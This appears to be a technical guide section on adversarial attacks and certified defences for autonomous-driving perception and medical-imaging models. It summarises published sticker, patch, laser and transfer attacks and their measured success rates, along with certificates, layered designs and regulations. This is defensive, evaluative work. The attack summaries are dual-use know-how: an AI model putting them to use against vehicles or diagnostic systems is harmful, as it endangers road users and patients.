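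Providers can use harmonised standards to show compliance with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and the EU's Official Journal has listed it. The first standard for the Act was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers quality management but does not set tests for adversarial robustness.

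The standard for that purpose is prEN 18282, a draft that supports the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed it as still under development in July 2026. The same list includes ISO/IEC 24029, a published international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks.

The CEN-CENELEC draft has clauses on adversarial testing, what triggers retesting during a system's life, and documentation. It lets providers use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in the technical documentation. A provider whose network is too large to certify could presumably submit the results of a strong adaptive attack instead.

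The marketplace's photo filter is probably not a high-risk system, but the draft can also apply to systems outside that category, and its headings match most of the release record above. Vehicles and medical devices are subject to further rules.

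## Driving: road signs, patches and the whole vehicle

An attacker can usually change only the scene outside a car, whereas an attacker on the marketplace website controls every pixel. A wrong answer from the website's classifier does the harm directly, but the output of a car's image model passes through a tracker, a planner and a controller before it affects the brakes. The hazard is that the car drives through a stop sign or hits someone, so the tests have to cover the whole vehicle.

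### What physical attacks change

Most physical attacks on driving either hide a real object or make the detector report one that isn't there. In a hiding attack, stickers on a stop sign or a pattern on a pedestrian's shirt keep the detector from reporting the sign or the pedestrian. In an appearing attack, a printed poster makes the detector report a nonexistent sign. Other attacks use patches or projected light on the road to change the steering. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is also vulnerable. Yan and Yin describe a laser attack that removes a real obstacle from the lidar's data, and an attack that deceives a camera and a lidar together.

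Neither an l2 nor an l-infinity ball describes a sticker attack on a road sign well. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a sign is 0.75 metres wide. The sign spans about 38 pixels at 40 metres and 150 at 10 metres. A sticker covering the sign can change every value in that square across its full range, so the l2 length of the change can reach 65 in the first image and 260 in the second, far beyond the usual certified radii. Yet the attacker cannot change any pixel elsewhere in the frame. A better perturbation set limits the size of the altered region relative to the object, allows any pixel values inside it, and covers the whole sequence of frames as the car approaches.

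### A test on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published hiding attacks on four car models from leading US brands. They drove each car at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to test. The team recreated three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and computed each on two public detectors, since they had no access to the cars' software. They ran each of the 30 combinations of function, attack and detector three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

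Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two defeated one car's stop-sign recognition in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between academic models.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful runs on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
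| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

The published success rates did not predict which attack would work, since FTE had the highest rate and never succeeded. The low average also understates the risk to owners of the car that failed every time. That car's speed-limit recognition resisted all the attacks, so a manufacturer has to test each function separately. However, three runs are too few to estimate success rates precisely. At 95% confidence, no successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%.

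### Spatial memorisation

Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason for the low success rate is spatial memorisation, in which the car stores a detected sign and its position until it has passed that position. To test for this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars retained the sign every time, whereas ordinary object tracking drops a lost object within about three seconds.

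A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If the moments are independent, and the attack works at moment *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, then

$$P(\text{hidden})=\prod_i p_i,\qquad P(\text{faked})=1-\prod_i(1-p_i).$$

Suppose a hiding attack works with probability 0.9 at each of 20 moments. It hides the sign throughout only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A much weaker appearing attack, which works with probability 0.1 at each moment, places a false sign in the car's memory 88% of the time.

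Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to success rates they measured outdoors on academic detectors, with the attacker knowing the model. RP2 averaged 56.8% success per frame but an estimated 6.6% per approach, and FTE averaged 47.5% per frame but an estimated 5.2% per approach. SIB has one version that hides a sign and another that fakes one, so the two kinds of attack can be compared directly. Its estimated success was 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. When the attacker didn't know the model, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%.

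Assuming independence favours the defender. Neighbouring frames show the same sticker from nearly the same angle in the same light, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. The slow speed also helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, or about 20 one-second moments. At 30 mph it takes less than four seconds, and an attack with a 0.9 chance of success in each of four moments would keep the sign hidden for the whole approach 66% of the time.

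Nor can memorisation explain all the results. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that failed has it.

### From the detector to the brakes

The same research group had already found in simulation that attacks can fool a detector without making the whole vehicle fail. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often four detectors found them. They then used these rates in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The attacks averaged about 45% success on the detectors alone, but the car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

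Part of that 45% came from counting signs that the detectors would have missed anyway. RP2 scored 71.2% against the detector YOLO v2, averaged over nine distance ranges. But YOLO v2 never detected an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and averaged over the same ranges, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time. The stickers therefore added only about five points. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, found the same problem in a newer simulator, where detectors missed the object without any attack in 14 of 100 sampled configurations. They also found that known camouflage attacks on vehicles weaken when the weather and the camera's path change. An attack test therefore needs an unaltered object, tested under the same conditions, as a control.

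The attacks also worked at the wrong distances to prevent a car from stopping in time. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 detected SIB's altered sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car needed to brake.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking, and the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs. One of the original attacks also succeeded when the car braked more gently, at 3.4 m/s². At that rate the car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and it ran the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A published pattern for a pedestrian's shirt caused simulated collisions in 47% of runs, and the redesigned version caused them in 82%. The earlier result of no violations thus held only for particular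 attacks, braking rates and tracker settings.

### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers the car, which changes what the camera records next. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs from a public competition in the CARLA simulator. The attacker knew the image model but not the rest of the program. Patches on the road stopped all three cars.

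Steering patches did worse. They changed the direction that the image model predicted in the programs TCP and NEAT, but the car stayed in its lane. Both programs have a rule to follow the GPS route when the model's prediction deviates too far from it. With that rule switched off, the attack forced TCP out of its lane, while NEAT still turned correctly, probably because of its controller. Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. No comparable rule overruled a false command to stop. An attacker who also knew the rules might do better, for example by keeping each deviation small enough to avoid triggering them.

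*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulated interference with the camera, including blur caused by sound waves and coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic signals. The driving score in the CARLA simulator multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each collision or traffic offence. Under continuous blur, the score of the program Transfuser fell from 100 to 0.13, and Interfuser's fell from 74 to 1.5, even though both programs also use lidar, which the attack did not affect.

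Interfuser has a safety controller and usually lost less of its score under attack than Transfuser, but it drove so cautiously that it timed out on the route even without an attack. The test used a single route, and Interfuser scored higher under attack than without one in three of nine stripe settings. The collapses in score are therefore much better evidence than the differences between middling scores.

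Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector for these attacks, which made no errors on 4,450 test samples. The test attacks were of the same three kinds as those used in training, and the researchers did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. Only 1,780 of the samples were clean, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At 20 frames per second, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms an hour.

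In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small, undefended research robots. False lane lines from a projector changed the steering without adding computing load. Running PGD on the robot changed the steering more, but cut the frame rate by 68.5%. A monitor of computing load could therefore detect the PGD attack but not the projected lane lines.

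In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran planners on live data in an Audi Q8 without letting them control the car. Each planner reads 97 numbers, such as the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles, and predicts the car's path. Altering every number by up to 0.05 moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres. The attack assumes access to the car's internal data, but it shows that a planner can turn small errors in perception into large errors in the path.

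### Certificates against patches

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced the best-known certificate against a single patch of limited size, *PatchCleanser*, in 2021. It covers parts of the image and relies on at least one cover hiding the whole patch:

1. Choose a set of masks, for example 36, so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is.
2. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
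3. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every possible second mask. If all of these two-mask images still give the minority answer, return it.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The image has a certificate if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. One mask covers the patch completely, so the masked image is the same as it would be without an attack, and the network labels it correctly. The answers in step 2 therefore cannot all agree on a wrong label. In step 3, a wrong minority answer fails when the second mask covers the patch, because the network then gives the right answer. A right minority answer from the mask that covers the patch always passes.

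On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reached 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. It works with any classifier, so an engineer can use it with an adversarially trained one. Its main disadvantage is speed, because classifying an image takes at least 36 passes through the classifier, and an attacker who makes the predictions disagree can force several hundred. A later method, *PatchCURE*, lets the engineer trade some certified accuracy for speed. A car could also save time by classifying only the cropped sign with a small network, but the step that finds and crops the sign would need its own guarantee.

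*ObjectSeeker* (2022) extends masking to object detectors. It runs the detector on many partly covered versions of the frame and merges the results, which can prove that a patch cannot hide a given object. It does not protect against false objects.

For segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle and so on, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) cover parts of the image and have a second model fill the gaps before the segmentation model runs. On ADE20K, a collection of general scenes, they certified that a patch covering 0.5% of the image could not change the labels of 48% of pixels on average. With a 1% patch, they could guarantee for 64% of pixels that any change to the label would raise an alarm. Filling the gaps repeatedly takes a lot of computation, so the method is hard to run at a camera's frame rate.

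None of these certificates covers a poster that replaces the whole sign, because masking the poster also removes the evidence that a sign is there.

### Certificates for camera and lidar together

Two published certificates cover several sensors at once. *COMMIT* (2024), one of the two, applies randomised smoothing to camera and lidar data together and certifies object detection against changes such as rotating or moving a vehicle in the scene. Its certified results for combined sensors were up to 48 percentage points better than those for a single sensor.

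*MMCert* (2024) assumes that an attacker can change only a limited number of pixels in a colour image and in the matching depth image, which records distances. It classifies many random samples of the pixels and takes a vote. If each sample keeps 1% of the pixels, and the attacker has changed 20 in the colour image and 10 in the depth image, a sample avoids all 30 with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The attacker can therefore affect at most 26% of the votes, and the answer cannot change if the leading label was more than 52 percentage points ahead.

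This works for a few scattered pixels but not for a sticker. A 50-by-50-pixel sticker would put an altered pixel in almost every sample, and the guarantee would disappear. Mohan and colleagues' result raises another difficulty, because certifying that a detected vehicle is approximately in the right place does not guarantee that the planner responds correctly.

### Several defences in tandem

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested four empirical defences against five digital attacks on steering models. No defence stopped all five attacks.

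| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Cut one attack's success from 59% to 39% on one model; four attacks still succeeded 90% of the time or more |
| Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs | Helped against two attacks |
| Monitoring the graphics processor | Noticed two attacks clearly and a third to some extent |
| Feature squeezing, which compares answers before and after simplifying the image | Caught 78% of attacked images, with false alarms on 5% of clean ones |

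(The adversarial training was a weak form that added ready-made attacked images to the training set, instead of attacking the model afresh as it learned.)

Deng and colleagues conclude that carmakers should run several defences together, but they did not test any combination. If four detectors each raised false alarms on 5% of clean frames, independently, at least one would do so on 18.5% of them. The combination might also provide less protection than it appears to, since He and colleagues had already broken feature squeezing and other combined defences. Deng and colleagues left out that attack because it takes 20 to 30 seconds per image, which is too long for a moving car, but an attacker who prints a patch can spend days preparing it.

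### A layered design

Layers are more useful when each one stops a different kind of failure. A design for sign recognition and steering might look like this:

| Layer | What it covers | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Masked classifier or detector | One patch, up to a stated size, that hides or relabels a sign; certified | Whole-sign posters, false signs, several patches |
| Adversarial training of the network inside it | Larger patches, shadows and projections; tested only | New kinds of attack |
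| Memory of detected signs | Hiding attacks that fail at some distance | A false sign that works briefly |
| Map and lidar | Signs missing from the map; projections without depth | A solid poster where the map is out of date |
| Verified planner | Small errors in speed and position; certified | Missing or invented objects |
| Steering limits and a safe fallback | Sudden departures from the lane | Unnecessary stops |

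A patch certificate is much more valuable if the car remembers the signs it has detected. If the car accepts a sign after one detection, a single certified frame guarantees that a patch within the stated size cannot hide the sign for the rest of the approach. Suppose the system has a 62% chance of certifying the sign at each of four independent moments. It would then certify the sign at least once on 98% of approaches. The real figure would be lower, because a sign that is hard to certify at one distance is probably hard to certify at the next.

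Accepting a sign after one detection also makes a sign easier to fake, so the engineer has to choose how many detections to require. The table uses the earlier example of 20 independent moments, with a hiding attack that works 90% of the time and an appearing attack that works 10% of the time.

| Detections required | Real sign stays hidden | False sign accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 39% | 61% |
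| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% |

No single number of required detections works well against both attacks, so the design needs the map. The car could accept a stop sign after one detection where the map shows a junction, and require five elsewhere. That rule depends on the car's position, so the threat model must include GPS spoofing.

The planner is the easiest layer to certify. Mohan and colleagues' simplest planner has 97 inputs and about 350,000 weights, which is within the range of branch-and-bound verifiers. The verifier would need a separate error limit for each input, because an error of 0.05 means something different for a distance in metres than for a heading in radians.

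The final test should drive the whole vehicle towards altered and unaltered signs at several speeds and braking rates, and count missed signs and false stops per approach. The attacker should know the map rule, the memory rule and the steering limits.

### What the vehicle rules require

Three documents influence what evidence a carmaker has to assemble, but none specifies a perturbation norm, a patch size or a minimum certified accuracy.

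**ISO 21448** (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. The carmaker has to identify the conditions that trigger these hazards, test the known ones, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard covers a stop sign half hidden by snow or old stickers, but it excludes cybersecurity threats, so a patch designed to fool the detector belongs in the security file. The same drive-past tests can be used in both the safety and security files if the team reports the results separately.

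**ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) applies to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements derived from hazards to the whole vehicle, evidence that the training and test data suit those requirements, and a structured argument that the component meets them. The carmaker maintains this argument after release. A certificate can support one step of the argument if the team can show why the certificate's perturbation set matches the hazard, but a CIFAR-10 score alone could not.

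**UN Regulation 155** is binding where countries apply it. In the European Union, it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. The carmaker must have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type, add protections and test that they work before approval. It must then monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of example threats includes interference with sensors but doesn't mention printed patches, so the carmaker has to include them in its own risk assessment.

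Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to type-approved cars. The Act leaves it to the EU's vehicle laws to take up those requirements.

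## Medical imaging: scans, clinicians and device updates

A hospital can often wait hours for a scan result, while a car has to act within milliseconds. The hospital therefore has time to certify individual scans, and it can also ask a radiologist to check the results. Defence is still difficult because the attacker may be the person who submits the image, and the disease may occupy only a few pixels.

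### Who might alter a scan

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry and expect it to adapt to AI. In their main example, an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier labels the photograph malignant. A dishonest clinic could submit photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer checks whose skin it is, the clinic could instead make an invisible change to the right patient's photograph, which the identity check wouldn't catch. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, note that skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, and that adversarial noise leaves those distinctive features intact.

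| Attacker | Possible goal | What the attacker controls | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic billing an insurer | Payment for a treatment | The camera and the file | Robust classifier, random audits |
| Company running a drug trial | Better-looking scans after treatment | Often the scanner and the file | Scanning by an independent site |
| Intruder on a hospital network | Blackmail, or a false diagnosis | Files after capture | Signature made at capture |
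| Hospital insider | Any of these | Files, perhaps the model | Signatures, access logs |

Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a hash of each image at the moment of capture. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and any later change to the file gives a different code. Hashing protects against a network intruder better than a certificate does, because it detects changes of every size. It does not protect against a clinic that controls the camera, since a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, and a well-chosen rotation can be enough to make a neural network misclassify the image.

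As of 2019, nobody had found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, although manipulation of billing codes was common. Opportunities for an attack do exist. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on unprotected servers in 67 countries. This shows that outsiders could read the images, but not that anyone altered them. Newer work on fake X-rays also demonstrates a capability without documenting an actual fraud.

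Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that adversarial examples resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the proposed remedies may do more harm than good. Finlayson and colleagues' own example gives this objection some force: a doctor words a record so that an algorithm approves a painkiller the patient badly needs. A hospital that blocks such workarounds should also provide a quick way to appeal.

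### Attacks without the model

An outside attacker usually doesn't have the hospital's model, so they have to compute the attack on a substitute. Bortsova and colleagues tested this with photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an attack that pushes AUC below 0.5 makes the model score the healthy image higher more often than not. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 2.6/255, a third of the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

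| What the attacker's substitute shares with the target | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Architecture and training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Architecture only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Training images only | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The attack was considerably weaker when the attacker had neither the target model's architecture nor its training images, but it still did damage in all three tasks. The last row may even overstate an outsider's success, because the substitute's images came from a separate half of the same dataset, and images from another hospital would probably differ more. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) finds that many transfer studies even let the substitute and target models share training data, which misrepresents the threat.

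All the networks in the table started from random weights. Developers more often start from a network trained on ImageNet, which can help the attacker. When the attacker's and target's retina models both started that way, the target's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 when they shared an architecture and to 0.24 when they didn't. On tissue slides, where ImageNet training brought no benefit, it made same-architecture attacks less effective.

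Bortsova and colleagues recommend keeping design details private and using fewer standard components, in addition to explicit defences, but only where this doesn't reduce performance much. At a small hospital, it often would. With about 3,900 retina images for development, a model pretrained on ImageNet had an AUC of 0.88, which fell to 0.13 under a same-architecture attack. A model trained from scratch fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but an AUC of 0.61 is too low to be of much use.

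Keeping medical images secret may offer little protection against attacks. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* shows that an attacker can use ordinary photographs to compute a single pattern that fools a medical classifier on many images.

(Some published transfer rates are too high to use. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report rates of 84.5% to 100% between vision transformers on medical images, but they never trained those networks on the medical tasks. Such a network gets most images wrong before any attack.)

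### Scanner differences and noise

A hospital could reasonably worry more about a new scanner than about an attacker. Suppose it takes 100,000 scans a year, 5,000 of which show disease. If the new scanner lowers the model's sensitivity (the share of diseased scans it flags) from 90% to 85%, the model misses disease in 250 more scans a year. An attacker who successfully altered one scan in 10,000 would cause ten errors a year.

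Adversarial inputs matter more if an intruder can alter every scan on the network, or if a fraudster profits from each error. But scanner differences affect every hospital that buys equipment, so testing for them should come first.

Random noise of the size used in attacks seems to be a minor problem. Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the adversarial changes among the pixels, which kept their size but destroyed their pattern. At the same limit as in the table, AUC on retina images fell from 0.86 to 0.85, and it didn't fall on the other two tasks.

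A new scanner or new processing software can change the contrast and brightness of images. These changes are more worrying because they shrink certified radii, as Sun and colleagues found. Certificates for the old scanner's images therefore don't guarantee what share of new images can be certified.

Measuring this takes more scans than it would photographs. If 5% of scans show disease, 400 scans from a new scanner include only 20 positives, and a measured sensitivity of 90% has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Reducing that error to about two points takes 200 positives, or 4,000 scans. The team can add positives from an archive, as long as they come from the same scanner.

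Another option is to degrade existing images deliberately. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* did this to compare radiologists and machines on the same degraded images. Ten radiologists read 720 mammography exams, each blurred to a different degree for each reader.

### Small lesions and large certificates

The usual certified radii need rethinking for scans. A chest X-ray of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has about 4.2 million values, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.5/2,048, or about one of the 4,096 brightness steps in a 12-bit file.

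Most networks shrink the image first, which helps. If each pixel of a 256 by 256 version is the average of an 8 by 8 block, a change to the original keeps at most one-eighth of its l2 length, so a radius of 0.5 on the small image covers a radius of 4 on the original.

Shrinking the image also leaves the lesion covering very few pixels. Suppose the X-ray is 400 mm wide and contains a 5 mm nodule that is brighter than its surroundings by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The nodule covers about eight pixels of the small image, and erasing it changes the image by an l2 distance of 0.1 × √8, or about 0.28. A model that certified "nodule" at radius 0.5 would have to keep that answer after someone erased the nodule, so a mathematically valid certificate would guarantee a medically wrong answer.

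The images with and without the nodule are 0.28 apart, so a model that classifies both correctly cannot have a certified radius above 0.14 on both. This breaks the earlier assumption that the true label never changes within the certified radius. Because a larger radius is not always an improvement, the team should measure the smallest change that removes the faintest lesion it has to find, and set the radius from that.

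Medical labels also limit what a test can show. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts in the mammography study were malignant. Specialists also often disagree about the right answer, so if a fraudster alters only borderline cases, an auditor may be unable to prove any of them wrong.

A missed cancer may be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to another examination. If robust training lowered sensitivity by eight percentage points, about the average loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the model would miss four more of every 50 patients with the disease.

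### HyCAS and adversarial training

Dhar and colleagues compared defences on four medical datasets. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Images | Adversarial training, clean | Under attack | HyCAS, clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Chest X-ray | 89.1% | 74.2% | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Colon tissue | 92.2% | 76.3% | 91.3% | 88.2% |
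| HAM10000, skin lesions | 75.2% | 54.2% | 74.6% | 65.8% |
| EyePACS, retina | 78.2% | 58.3% | 77.6% | 71.8% |

The experiments did not include an undefended network, so they don't show how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy on medical images. A team has to train networks with and without adversarial training on its own scans to find out.

The paper's headline empirical gain of up to 3.1 points is over CTRW, a defence that redraws its network's weights at random. Under APGD on HAM10000, HyCAS scored 67.8% and CTRW 64.7%. The standard deviation across the five training runs was about 3.4 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 and could easily be due to chance. HyCAS also has identical figures under PGD and the stronger APGD on all four datasets, including the standard deviations, while most of the other defences did worse under APGD, so one set of results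 may be a copy of the other. The attacks also held HyCAS's internal noise fixed, which makes all its figures under attack optimistic.

These are the certified results at noise level 1.0:

| Images | Method | Radius 0 | l2 0.5 | l2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Chest X-ray | Plain smoothing | 66.4% | 42.9% | 22.8% |
| | Adaptive smoothing | 69.9% | 52.9% | 34.1% |
| | HyCAS | 71.7% | 60.6% | 41.4% |
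| HAM10000 | Plain smoothing | 84.7% | 54.3% | 21.2% |
| | Adaptive smoothing | 86.9% | 57.4% | 34.6% |
| | HyCAS | 88.2% | 61.9% | 38.5% |

The headline certified gain of 7.3 points is the difference between 41.4% and 34.1% on X-rays. This gap is too large to be sampling error with about 2,000 test images, though the doubts about HyCAS's proof apply here too. One of the baselines is also suspect, because plain smoothing at noise level 0.25 supposedly certifies 15.7% of X-rays at radius 1.0, but the largest radius it can certify with the stated 100,000 copies is 0.95.

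These accuracies are too low for clinical use. About 67% of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so a program that labelled every image a mole would have 67% certified accuracy at every radius on a test set with the same mix. HyCAS has 61.9% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 65.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. It is surely the better classifier, but overall accuracy doesn't show this. A hospital would need the certified accuracy for melanomas alone, which Dhar and colleagues don't report.

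### Certified outlines of organs and lesions

Many medical models outline an organ or a tumour instead of naming a disease. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) applies denoised smoothing to this task, using a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs as the denoiser. The method segments 100 noisy copies of each scan, so every pixel has 100 votes. It certifies a pixel's label within a radius of 0.67σ if a statistical test shows with high confidence that the true vote share exceeds 75%. Otherwise, it abstains on that pixel. It also corrects for testing thousands of pixels at once.

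They measure the result with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined area. A perfect match scores 1. These are the scores for one network on chest X-rays:

| Certified l2 radius | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, undefended | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

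The lung scores are good enough to be useful, but the collarbones score worse, and a small tumour probably would too, because noise hides small structures and the denoiser cannot restore them. On a 512 by 512 image, even the largest radius guarantees the result only against a change of a third of one brightness step, out of 255, in every pixel.

The scores also leave out pixels on which the method abstained, and those tend to lie around the edges of small structures. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels, and the method labels 60 correctly and abstains on the other 40. Ignoring the abstentions gives a Dice score of 1, while counting them as misses gives 0.75. The second figure is the relevant one for radiotherapy, because the edge determines what the beam hits.

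### A worked example with 1,000 scans

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease. The model flags 90% of diseased scans (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity), so it flags 45 diseased and 95 healthy scans. Radiologists read only those 140 scans, so nobody reads the other 860, which include scans from five patients with the disease.

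The certified sensitivity is 60% at an l2 radius of 0.5, close to HyCAS's certified accuracy. The hospital now adds a rule that radiologists also read every scan without a certificate at that radius. These illustrative numbers show the result:

| Model's result | Disease | Healthy | Total | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified "disease" | 30 | 35 | 65 | Radiologist |
| Certified "clear" | 1 | 570 | 571 | Nobody |
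| No certificate | 19 | 345 | 364 | Radiologist |

The abstention rate is 36.4%, and radiologists read 429 scans instead of 140. At three minutes each, the 289 extra reads take about 14 hours.

Without the rule, an attacker limited to changes below 0.5 might hide any of the 20 diseased scans that lack a certified "disease" answer. With it, at least 45 of the 50 diseased scans always reach a radiologist. The model answers "disease" on those 45 before any attack, so no altered version within the radius can have a certified "clear" answer. The attacker can hide only the five that the model already gets wrong. (With smoothing, each certificate carries the usual small chance of error.)

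The rule also helps when nobody attacks. If radiologists detect 90% of the disease in the scans they read, they find about 44 patients with the rule instead of 40 or 41 without it. Each additional patient found takes roughly 80 extra reads, which some hospitals would consider worthwhile.

An intruder could still force abstentions until radiologists had to read all 1,000 scans. Computing time is less of a problem. If each pass took one millisecond, a few processors could certify all 1,000 overnight, but with HyCAS a single scan would take one processor nearly two hours.

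### What a clinician's review catches

A radiologist who reads the scan independently is a strong defence against adversarial noise. The noise leaves the lesion in place, so the radiologist can make the right diagnosis even without noticing the alteration. Bortsova and colleagues found that noise at their chosen limit was subtle but visible on X-rays and almost invisible on retina and tissue images, although they judged this themselves, without a panel of medical experts.

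Review can't catch errors in scans that the model clears, because nobody looks at those scans. It can also fail on borderline cases, where a radiologist who sees the model's answer first may go along with it. The software should therefore ask for the radiologist's own finding before it shows the model's.

Review also gives little protection when the attacker changes what the picture shows. According to the Radiological Society of North America's release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), neither radiologists nor large language models can easily tell AI-generated X-rays from real ones. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, reports that only seven of the study's 17 radiologists spotted the fakes when they didn't know its purpose. With so few readers, the true share of radiologists who would spot them could be anywhere from 18% to 67%.

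JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that more experienced radiologists were no better at detecting fakes, and that radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. That accuracy would help a fraudster, because a skilled radiologist would confirm the disease shown in the fake. A robust classifier wouldn't stop the fraud, because the image does show disease. The protection has to come from the scanner. RSNA describes proposals to attach a cryptographic signature, linked to the technologist, when the scanner captures the image.

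### Device rules and planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers planned changes to AI models in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan sets out which changes the maker will make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission for each one. Knobbe Martens also notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding.

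Broader draft guidance from the FDA covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the 67-page draft from January 2025. The draft's cybersecurity section lists evasion among the threats to AI. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026).

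Under section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of a device whose software can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and a list of the software's components. The section sets no perturbation limit or minimum robust accuracy.

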